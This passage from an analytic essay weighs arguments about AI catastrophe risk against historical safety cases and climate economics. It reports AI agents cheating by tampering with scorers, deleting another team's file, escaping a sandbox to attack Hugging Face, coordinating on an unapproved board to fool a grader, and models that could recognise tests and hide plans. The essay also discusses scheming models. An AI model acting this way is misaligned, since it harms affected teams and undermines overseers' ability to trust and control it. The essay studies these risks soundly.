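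The best reply is that developers can raise a model's abilities a little at a time, test it at every step, and stop when its behavior gets worse. This is sensible for failures that people can see and survive, such as an agent filling in invoices incorrectly. It works less well for an agent that has just become able to empty the company's accounts without anyone noticing, since the first failure may be hidden or impossible to undo.

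### Counting the possible goals

If behavior can't settle what a future system will want, perhaps arithmetic can. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined an argument of this sort in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He uses "schemer" for a model that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. The argument runs:

1. A model that is not scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well in training.
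2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because whatever it wants, behaving well for now helps it to get power later.
3. So many more scheming goals than other goals are compatible with a high score.
4. Therefore training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith puts more trust in what he calls a hazy version of the argument, which is that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves real weight unless somebody can explain why training would avoid it. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-pursuing AI systems that are sophisticated enough to scheme.

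Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network has learned to label 1,000 photos as cats or dogs, and somebody shows it ten new ones. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to label the new photos, and each is compatible with a perfect score on the old ones. Only one is completely correct, so by counting, the network has less than a 0.1% chance of getting all ten right. Yet a network that labels 97% of new photos correctly will get all ten right about 74% of the time.

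Their example refutes the strict version of the argument. Counting works when some process makes the possibilities about equally likely, as shuffling does for a deck of cards. Nearly every order is a jumble, so a shuffled deck will be jumbled. A new deck comes out of its box sorted, although it has the same number of possible orders. Unless there is reason to think that training selects goals the way shuffling selects orders, inferring "training will probably produce a schemer" from "there are more scheming goals" just applies the principle of indifference to goals, and so rests on ignorance.

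However, Belrose and Pope also conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument that scheming is likely doesn't show that it is this unlikely. Networks generalize well from photos because training favors some solutions over others, and the chance of scheming depends on whether training also favors honest models over schemers. Carlsmith considers reasons on both sides. Training may favor schemers because their goals can be very simple, but it may also penalize the effort they spend working out when to pretend. Researchers can test these claims about training.

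Pachocki offers a more direct reason for concern. He says that when developers take a model that seems well-meaning and train it hard to achieve very difficult objectives, it can learn to bend its well-meaning thoughts to reach them, much as people rationalize. He says this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents with another company's model. This concern doesn't depend on counting goals, and researchers could test it by adding more of this training and seeing whether the behavior gets worse.

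### What AI agents did in 2026

Researchers have much more evidence about behavior than they did when Carlsmith wrote. The security company Gray Swan tests how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. These are some of the results, including figures that Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports:

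| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Nobody can tell what any of these models aims to do by examining its internal workings, yet the worst cheats almost 80 times as often as the best. Opacity therefore can't determine how often a model cheats. The most likely cause is how each company trains its models. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 also cheats less than Claude Opus 5, so better models don't have to behave worse.

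The exact figures are uncertain. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times, and the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Even if a model never cheated in 125 runs (25 scenarios, five times each), the divide-by-3 rule would only put its rate below 2.4%. Vaid also found that agents copy one another, so a model that rarely cheats in these tests might cheat more in a team with a model that cheats often.

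Cheating on a task is also much less serious than seizing power, but some incidents outside such tests were more serious than cheating. Faisal describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the isolated system meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a UK safety evaluation found that agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorized actions online.

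*Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping and deception. These cases prove that agents sometimes act this way, but we can't tell how often, because nobody has counted all the times agents behaved well.

Pachocki also says that during the Hugging Face attack, the agents kept to one limit by not trying to manipulate people, but did other things that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. Training hadn't given them arbitrary goals, as the counting argument would predict, but it hadn't reliably given them the intended ones either. Some lessons carried over to the new situation and others didn't, and nobody had a theory that could have predicted which would.

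### How far should ignorance move an estimate?

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would do serious harm if it could. The model then passes a long series of tests. If a dangerous model would be only a tenth as likely to pass as a safe one, the odds of danger fall from 1:4 to 1:40, or about a 2.4% chance. But if a dangerous model would recognize the tests and be just as likely to pass, the chance stays at 20%.

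Opacity matters in this second case, where it can keep the official from lowering the estimate. But it gives no reason to raise the estimate from 20% to 90%, and someone who started at 1% would likewise have to stay at 1%.

Evidence of how systems behave can raise or lower the estimate. The attack on Hugging Face should raise it for anyone who thought developers could already make agents stay within their limits, while anyone who thought training inevitably produces models that cheat should lower it somewhat because of GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%. Faisal also reports that in August Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously, which is a reason to take even petty cheating seriously.

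Pachocki's conclusion that nobody can yet vouch for much more capable systems is therefore well supported, partly by what agents have done and partly by the lack of any theory for predicting from a good record how a system will behave in new conditions. MIRI's forecast of extinction needs much more support, because it requires both that training usually produces harmful aims in very capable systems and that such systems could overcome human resistance. The tests of 2026 don't establish the first claim, and we can't infer the second from how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks.

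## What if the argument for safety, or for doom, is itself mistaken?

MIRI's forecast of extinction and Landgrebe and Smith's case that machines can never have general intelligence are both long chains of reasoning, and one bad step could invalidate either. Someone who has checked such an argument and found no mistake should still allow for having missed one. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out how much difference this possibility makes.

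Suppose scientists report that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. They have really calculated the chance of catastrophe *if their argument is sound*. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The total chance of catastrophe is the chance if the argument is sound plus the chance if it is flawed, each weighted by how likely that case is. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The flawed case then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The sound case adds only about one in a billion, so the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so the scientists could hardly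 reduce it by refining their original calculation.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if readers checked them all as closely as those in the top journals. Many papers also have flaws that aren't serious enough for retraction.

Doubt about an argument can also lower a risk estimate. An estimate of one in a billion can hardly fall, so doubt nearly always raises it. Doubt nearly always lowers an estimate of 99%, which can hardly rise. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is 1 in 1,000, an estimate of 10% barely changes.

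Ord and colleagues admit that their argument could be wrong. But even someone who thinks it has a 90% chance of being wrong, and who would otherwise accept the reported probability of one in a billion, should arrive at 0.9 × one in a billion + 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million, which is a hundred times the reported figure.

### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a general theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. If these have a 99%, 95% and 98% chance of being good enough, the whole argument has a 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98, or 92%, chance of being sound. History has examples of each going wrong:

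- **Theory.** In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat out of the Earth to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which produces heat inside the Earth. The true age is about 4.5 billion years.
- **Model.** In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the nuclear theory but had left the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, out of their model.
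- **Calculation.** In 1999, NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's expected metric ones.

### Could a bomb set the air on fire?

The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb had to decide how far to trust an argument for safety. *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that at a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, Edward Teller raised the fear that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and fuse more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere had burned. The physicist Arthur Compton called this "the ultimate catastrophe" and thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk it, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, later told Horgan that the idea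 was "absolute nonsense" (*Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*).

Burning air gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation, and the fire can keep spreading only if it gains energy faster than it loses it. In a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues found that the losses were always larger. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on the blog Restricted Data, thinks the physicists probably reasoned similarly before the first nuclear test in 1945, though he isn't sure.

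Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, as Wiescher notes in lecture slides, so the 1946 report assumed that they fuse much more easily than anyone expected. This protected the conclusion against an error in the fusion rate, but not against overlooking a reaction, as the Castle Bravo designers did eight years later. Teller and his colleagues admitted that "some other less simple mode of burning" remained a distant possibility, and they asked for more research.

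The project's official history added a separate argument, that matter in the observable universe is generally stable. If runaway fusion were easy to set off, astronomers should see the results. This evidence didn't depend on calculations about nitrogen, but it was weaker than it sounded, because the same history conceded that almost nothing was known about why stars explode.

Later work made the reassurance much stronger. Weapons designers found that fusion is hard to start even on purpose. In 1979, two scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require seawater with twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most easily, and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons. That is more than a million times the yield of Castle Bravo, so even an error by a factor of a thousand would not change the conclusion.

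### Cosmic rays and the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) smashes protons together. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, answered with a natural experiment. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and about 250,000 of them hit the Earth every second with at least the energy of an LHC collision. That adds up to more than 3 × 10²² collisions over 4.5 billion years. Physicists expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of the LHC's two main detectors, so the Earth has already been through the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programs.

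This argument doesn't depend on any theory of black holes, so a mistake in such a theory cannot undermine it. But it has a gap, because the LHC's beams meet head-on and could create something slow enough to stay in the Earth. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever they create keeps moving fast and might fly straight through.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, addressed this gap with a series of arguments:

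1. Physicists expect a microscopic black hole to evaporate almost instantly.
2. If it doesn't, it should keep the electric charge of the particles that formed it, because the process that would remove the charge relies on much the same physics as evaporation. Matter slows charged objects down, so the Earth and the Sun would have trapped such black holes from cosmic rays long ago, and both still exist.
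3. If a black hole is somehow both stable and uncharged, it either grows too slowly to matter or would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

The last argument covers every possibility with two overlapping cases. Black holes could form at the LHC only if space has extra dimensions that make gravity stronger at very short distances. If this effect ends below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter), a black hole would take longer than the natural lifetime of the solar system to become dangerous. If it extends beyond about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed stars that have lasted a billion years or more. Giddings and Mangano assumed that black holes grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in stars.

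Each argument is a backup in case the previous one fails. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If both rely on the same doubtful assumption, the second may add almost nothing. The argument about charge is a better backup than an independent argument would be, because if physicists are wrong about evaporation, they are probably also wrong that a black hole can lose its charge.

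In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the legal scholar Johnson (2017) is less reassured, and suspects that the LHC's safety reviewers were looking for reasons to support a conclusion they had already reached. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might. A 2003 review then relied on such black holes evaporating, which a leading physicist questioned a year later. A 2008 review added the argument from dense stars, and four of the five people who wrote it worked at CERN, which runs the LHC. Ellis later called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion", by which he meant that the cosmic-ray argument always settles the matter. But a reviewer who expects to find no danger may check less carefully.

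Reviewers had missed a flaw in the safety case for an earlier American collider, which relied partly on the fact that the Earth and the Moon have survived cosmic rays. Even if cosmic-ray collisions often destroyed planets, anyone alive to consider the question would be on one that had survived. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005. The original conclusion held up when they corrected the argument, and they put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

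### Physics has laws for this and intelligence does not

The web developer Maciej Ceglowski opens his skeptical talk about AI, *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), with the story of the burning atmosphere. He says the physicists trusted their calculation because the laws of nuclear reactions were "straightforward and fairly well understood". He later says our understanding of the mind is about where alchemy was in the seventeenth century, so he thinks people who fear superintelligence have little basis for their fear. In his view, nobody can define intelligence, so nobody knows whether it can be maximized, and a mind much smarter than ours might be crippled by despair.

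This contrast undermines reassurance at least as much as alarm. The physicists could dismiss Teller's fear because they knew enough to compare the heat that burning air gains with the heat it loses. If they had understood nitrogen as poorly as we understand intelligence, they could not have told Compton either that the test was safe or that it would probably burn the atmosphere. Without laws to calculate from, people should distrust estimates that put the risk from AI at one in a billion or at 99%.

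Alchemy is a good comparison for the same reason. The alchemists never made gold, which suggests that people without a theory fail at their most ambitious projects, though AI developers have a training method that works without one. But Ceglowski also mentions that the alchemists were being poisoned by the mercury they worked with. Their ignorance of chemistry did not protect them from it.

Another of Cegłowski's arguments better supports the case for caution. He says people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have little hope of programming perfect values into a machine that keeps redesigning itself. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) agrees that this is a good reason not to try, and recommends AI systems with limited tasks and room for error. If engineers are as careless as he says, people have more reason to worry about what those engineers build.

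Ceglowski also offers what he calls the outside view. If strangers in robes make a brilliant case that a UFO is coming, you have reason from experience to distrust them even if you can't find the mistake, and he thinks believers in superintelligence deserve the same distrust. MIRI answers that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. Both have a point about P(A), the probability that an argument is sound. But the outside view doesn't address how dangerous AI would be if the argument for doom were wrong, and even people who distrust everything that believers in doom say still have to ask that.

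AI also lacks the other things that made the physicists' reassurances credible. We know of no natural experiment in which a superintelligence has appeared thousands of times without doing harm. Backup arguments are possible, but some share a weakness. A developer might argue that a model is safe because it behaves well in tests and because its written reasoning contains no bad plans. If the model can recognize a test and hide its plans, both arguments fail. Keeping the model away from bank accounts and laboratories would still give some protection.

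### Discounting both kinds of argument about AI

Suppose someone thinks an argument that superintelligence is impossible is 90% likely to be sound, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the argument is flawed. Superintelligence cannot cause a catastrophe if the argument is sound, so the total risk is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Even someone who finds the argument very convincing can therefore face a risk that nobody would accept from an airliner.

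Suppose someone else thinks an argument for a 99% chance of doom is 50% likely to be sound, and again gives catastrophe a 10% chance if the argument is flawed. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.1, or about 55%, which is far below 99% but still very high. A 50% chance of soundness is not especially low for a long argument. If an argument has seven steps, and each is 90% likely to hold given the steps before it, the chance that they all hold is only 48%.

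The impossibility argument and the doom argument contradict each other, so at most one is sound, and the probabilities of their being sound cannot add up to more than 100%. Someone who has read both might give a 30% chance to the impossibility argument being sound, 20% to the doom argument, and 50% to both being flawed. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% when both are flawed, the overall risk is 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.1, or about 25%.

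Readers make rough versions of this adjustment without a formula. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a reviewer for The Argument complains that the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves important assumptions undefended. The reviewer still does not conclude that there is nothing to worry about, because an undefended assumption may be true.

The 10% in these examples is invented, and the formula cannot replace it with a better number. Changing it has very different effects on the two results:

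| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Risk after a 90% convincing argument for impossibility | Risk after a 50% convincing argument for 99% doom |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 55% |
| 50% | 5% | 75% |

For the person who believes in impossibility, all the remaining risk comes from the invented number, so changing that number fiftyfold changes the risk fiftyfold. For the person who half believes in doom, the risk is at least 49.5% whatever the number is. Lowering that figure requires finding a weakness in the argument for doom.

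Ord and colleagues say the hardest part of their formula to estimate is the chance of disaster if an argument turns out to be flawed. They applied the formula to the LHC, supposing for illustration that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the risk would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a low number. A physicist could at least start to justify it, because even if the safety argument is flawed, a disaster still requires extra dimensions and black holes that never evaporate and grow unusually fast.

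People can break the number down similarly for AI. If Landgrebe and Smith's argument fails, superintelligence could still be impossible for some other reason, people might never build it, or it might do no great harm. Someone who sees a 50% chance that people would build it, and a 20% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, gets a 10% chance of catastrophe. But both estimates depend on the same disputed reference classes and theories as before.

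A critic may object that this reasoning could make anything look dangerous, since no argument for the safety of dropping a pencil is certain either. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two tiny risks cancel out. With AI, people have described how building it could lead to catastrophe and how *not* building it could, such as by leaving us without a cure for the next pandemic. Those risks cancel out only if they are about the same size, and the philosopher Huw Price has asked which side should bear the burden of proof when nobody can show that they are.

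## Does more uncertainty mean more expected harm, as with climate change?

Doubt about an argument raises very low estimates of risk and lowers very high ones. Some climate researchers make the stronger claim that greater uncertainty about warming always means greater expected damage. If the same were true of AI, our failure to understand intelligence would favor caution regardless of anyone's best guess about the danger.

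### Why a wider range of warming means more expected damage

*Climate sensitivity* is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) put the best estimate at about 3°C and the likely range at 2 to 4.5°C. They think that range is a reason to worry more, though people often cite it as a reason to delay cutting emissions. They argue that damage is a *convex* function of warming, meaning that each extra degree does more damage than the one before.

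Suppose damage equals the square of the warming. If warming will certainly be 3 degrees, the damage is 9. If warming is equally likely to be 1.5 or 4.5 degrees, the average warming is still 3, but the damage will be either 2.25 or 20.25, which averages 11.25. The average damage is higher because 1.5 degrees of extra warming adds more damage than 1.5 degrees less warming removes.

The general rule, called Jensen's inequality, is that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. When damage is the square of warming, expected damage equals the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the mean. In the example the standard deviation is 1.5, so expected damage is 3² + 1.5² = 11.25.

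Lewandowsky and colleagues also ran simulations in which average warming stayed at 3 degrees while the standard deviation grew from 0.5 to 2.5. The chance of less than 2 degrees of warming rose from 0.9% to 42.5%, and the chance of more than 5 degrees rose from 0.06% to 14.5%. Expected damage still rose, from about 9.3 to 14.8, because a few very hot outcomes outweighed many mild ones.

Similarly, builders of sea walls who expect the sea to rise by half a meter, with a standard deviation of 0.36 meters, need to raise the walls by about a meter to keep the risk of flooding the same.

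Lewandowsky and colleagues extend the argument to disagreement among experts, where it is weaker. If two equally credible experts both put the chance of passing some dangerous temperature at 20%, the overall chance is 20%. If one says 1% and the other says 39%, the overall chance is still 20%. Disagreement makes it more likely that the true chance is close to 39%, but it does not by itself raise the overall chance.

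### Ignorance does not change the world

Lewandowsky wrote in a blog post that greater uncertainty means that expected damages "will necessarily be greater than anticipated". The writer Ben Pile called this absurd. He wrote that being unsure how a die will land does not affect which face comes up, and that "uncertainty has no relation to actual risk." The climate scientist Judith Curry quoted his long objection on her blog and asked readers to judge it.

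Pile is right about actual harm. If climate sensitivity is 3 degrees, the damage in the example will be 9, whatever anyone believes. But people must choose a policy before they know the sensitivity, so they have to use expected harm. Suppose a player rolls a die and must pay the square of the result in dollars. The average roll is 3.5, and 3.5² is 12.25, but the average payment is (1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25 + 36)/6, or about $15.17. A player who sets aside $12.25 for each roll will probably run out of money, even though not knowing the result doesn't affect the die.

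Pile also points out that people sometimes overestimate risks. Jensen's inequality doesn't correct for this, because it relates expected damage to the spread of the estimates. If their mean is too high, expected damage will probably be too high as well.

The distinction between actual and expected harm also weakens a remark by Lewandowsky and colleagues that any research that reduces uncertainty will lower expected damage. This is true only if the research leaves the central estimate unchanged. In the two-outcome example, perfect research would change expected damage to either 2.25 or 20.25, which still average 11.25, so research can reduce harm only by helping people act differently.

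### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman went further and argued that uncertainty about catastrophes can make the expected loss unlimited. His argument concerns the *tail* of a probability distribution, the far end where the extreme outcomes are. In a thin tail, probabilities shrink very quickly as outcomes get more extreme. In a fat tail, they shrink slowly. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, compares two distributions that agree about the chance of 4.5 degrees of warming but disagree greatly about 20 degrees:

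| Warming of at least | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 36% | 23% |
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 10°C | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails are almost unavoidable when people learn from limited experience. Even if warming follows a thin-tailed bell curve, nobody knows how wide the curve is. Scientists therefore have to average over narrow and wide curves, and the wide ones fatten the tail. More data are of limited help, because extreme events are too rare for scientists to learn how common they are.

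Whether a fat tail makes the expected loss unlimited depends on how fast losses grow compared with how fast probabilities shrink. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing $1 billion, and each disaster ten times as costly is a fifth as likely. The $1 billion disaster adds $100 million to the expected loss, the $10 billion one adds $200 million, the $100 billion one adds $400 million, and the total grows without limit. If each were instead only a twentieth as likely as the last, the disasters would add $100 million, $50 million, $25 million and so on, and the total would never exceed $200 million.

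The losses in Weitzman's model grow so fast because it makes a common assumption in economics, that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as a person's consumption approaches zero. He called the result the *dismal theorem*. Taken literally, it implies that society should give up nearly all its income to reduce warming slightly. Weitzman did not recommend this, but he concluded that economists should not trust an analysis of climate policy that leaves out the worst cases.

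He also limited the loss himself by giving the survival of civilization a very large but finite value, but the answer then depends on that value. In one of his examples, people value survival at 1,000 times their current consumption and face a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. They should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to prevent it. If they valued survival at 100 times their consumption, the same formula would give about 33%.

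William Nordhaus, another economist who studied climate change, replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem needs more than a fat tail. The tail has to be very fat or people have to be very averse to risk, and the harm must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. He thinks unlimited harm is unrealistic. If it were possible, people should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of its hitting the Earth were 1 in 10 to the power of a million.

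Nordhaus also looked at economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe collapses were fairly common, but the worst were too rare to meet the theorem's conditions unless people are more averse to risk than they normally seem to be. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but less useful for extreme climate change, because no country in the data had warmed by 10 degrees.

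Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered an earlier version of this criticism, saying that his basic idea does not depend on the exact mathematics. He points out that Nordhaus uses the same assumption about the value of an extra dollar in his own models, and that economists choose their formulas for damage at high temperatures largely out of habit. That is a fair criticism of confident forecasts, but it doesn't support the claim that the expected loss is infinite. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that extreme events need careful analysis and that no universal rule shows when cost-benefit analysis stops working.

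If harm has a limit, a fat tail may even justify less action than a thin one. In the table, the thin-tailed distribution gives a higher chance of at least 2 degrees of warming, so it can imply more expected harm if the hottest outcomes are not much worse than the merely hot ones. Pindyck adds that a significant chance of a huge, preventable loss is enough to justify insurance against catastrophe, even without a fat tail. But if there were a dozen possible catastrophes and each seemed worth 10% of national income to avoid, the total would be 120%, more than society could pay.

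Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among other catastrophes that might be as bad as extreme climate change, though he felt that none was nearly as critical. His theorem adds little to the case for worrying about such systems. Extinction would be an enormous loss, but it can happen only once, so the expected loss is its probability multiplied by whatever value people place on survival, and we still have to estimate that probability.

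Even an enormous expected loss doesn't show which policy to choose. Nordhaus observes that if no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, they should not affect the choice. Similarly, the benefits of a rule for AI companies should include only the catastrophes it would prevent.

### Four conditions and how AI compares

The argument that more uncertainty about warming means more expected damage relies on four conditions:

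1. People know the mechanism that produces the harm.
2. They know its direction: more warming does more damage.
3. The damage curve is convex.
4. The central estimate stays put as the range around it widens.

Climate change meets these conditions fairly well, but AI meets them only in part. Greenhouse gases trap heat, economic models consistently show damage accelerating beyond a small amount of warming, and evidence from the distant past and from modern measurements points to a sensitivity of around 3 degrees.

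*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with climate change, where scientists can define and measure harms such as rising seas and lost species. The paper says that people cannot list everything that might go wrong with the most advanced AI. It suggests that one team write detailed stories of possible disasters and that insurance experts then estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta.

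Carpenter and colleagues expect this work to reduce both exaggerated fears and complacency, since a vaguely described disaster may look much less likely once someone has to describe each step. People already understand some of the steps for AI, such as how training can teach an agent to cheat. But nobody has an equivalent of the physics that connects carbon dioxide to temperature, so nobody can draw a damage curve for AI with much confidence.

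A more capable AI system can do more harm, but it can also do more good, including by helping to make other systems safe. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company on the assumption that danger rises with capability and falls with knowledge about safety. With no slowdown, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. If the company first devotes its computing power to safety research, and later gives that research all the computing power it can spare, the chance falls to 8% and the company still reaches the same capability.

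Gan acknowledges that these figures come from judgments, not measurements, and he assumes from the start that capability brings danger. The model shows that even if this assumption is right, uncertainty about capability is only part of the problem. People also have to know how much protection safety research provides, and Gan says that nobody does.

The possibility of extinction puts a ceiling on the damage curve. Suppose that harm accelerates as AI systems get more powerful, until they are powerful enough to kill everyone. Beyond that level, more power cannot add to the harm. The curve bends upward until it reaches the ceiling and then goes flat, so Jensen's inequality does not apply to the whole curve. Near the ceiling, a wider range of possible power levels can lower expected harm, because the low end now includes outcomes that some people survive, while the high end cannot get any worse.

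Climate change and AI also differ in their best outcomes. If climate sensitivity is very low, warming does little damage. For AI, Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider outcomes from extinction to extraordinary economic abundance, so a wider range can add huge gains as well as huge losses.

A wide range of outcomes is especially attractive to someone who can back out. A project that is equally likely to gain or lose $10 million is worth nothing on average if the owner has to see it through, but it is worth $5 million if the owner can cancel it for free after learning which it will be. Doubling both the possible gain and the possible loss doubles the value of the project with the right to cancel. *Pilot Early, Commit Late (2026)* makes this point about companies that try AI on a small scale, where uncertainty can raise the value of a trial with limited losses.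 Uncertainty adds this value only while there is still time to cancel, and nobody can cancel after extinction.

The better the future could be, the more risk it could justify. If extinction has a value of 0 and life as it is now has a value of 4, a best possible future worth 5 would justify at most a 20% chance of extinction, because 0.8 × 5 = 4. One worth 40 would justify up to a 90% chance, because 0.1 × 40 = 4. If there is no limit to how good the future could be, then for any risk short of certainty, some possible future would be good enough to justify it.

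Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might prefer not to build transformative AI if some risk remained. They can reverse that preference only by assuming that life can get better without limit, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety. *Hedging the Singularity (2026)* describes earlier work by the economist Charles Jones, who found that people accept less risk of extinction if they are more averse to risk, or if they already live well and so have more to lose.

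Lewandowsky and colleagues kept average warming fixed to separate the effect of a wider range from the effect of a higher average. But people who discover that they know less than they thought often change both the range and the average. Suppose someone was sure that warming would be 3 degrees, then found a mistake in the reasoning and now gives an even chance to 0.5 or 3.5 degrees. This person is more uncertain than before, but the average has dropped from 3 degrees to 2. If damage is the square of warming, expected damage has fallen from 9 to 6.25.

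There is no agreed central estimate for AI to hold fixed, so losing faith in an argument can change when a person expects superintelligence as well as how uncertain they are. Someone who doubts an argument that it is near should become more uncertain and expect it later, while doubting an argument that it is impossible should also increase their uncertainty but make them expect it sooner.

### On which side of the threshold is the best guess?

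Even if the average does stay put, a wider range can raise or lower the danger. Suppose an AI system will do grave harm if its capability passes 120 on some scale, and that people's uncertainty about its capability follows a bell curve. The chance of harm then depends on the mean and the standard deviation:

| Mean estimate of capability | Standard deviation 10 | Standard deviation 20 |
|---|---|---|
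| 100 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 140 | 97.7% | 84.1% |

With a mean of 100, the threshold is two standard deviations above the best guess. Doubling the standard deviation puts it only one above, which raises the chance of harm almost sevenfold. With a mean of 140, the best guess is already past the threshold, so doubling the standard deviation mainly adds cases in which the system is too weak to do harm. If the standard deviation kept growing, the chance of harm would approach 50% in both cases but never cross it.

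Uncertainty about where the threshold lies has the same effect. Suppose the mean is 100 with a standard deviation of 10, but the threshold of 120 is a guess that also has a standard deviation of 10. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1, and the chance of harm rises from 2.3% to 7.9%. Some people say that nobody knows how intelligent a machine must be to become dangerous. If they expect machines to stay well below that level, this uncertainty is a reason to worry more.

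The same arithmetic applies to real estimates. The median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the AI Futures Project's example has a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. These are different outcomes, but suppose each figure is the share of a bell curve that lies past a threshold. Doubling the standard deviation would raise the 3% to about 17% and lower the 75% to about 63%. The expert would have much more reason to worry and the forecasters slightly less, though a 63% chance of losing control would still be a serious risk.

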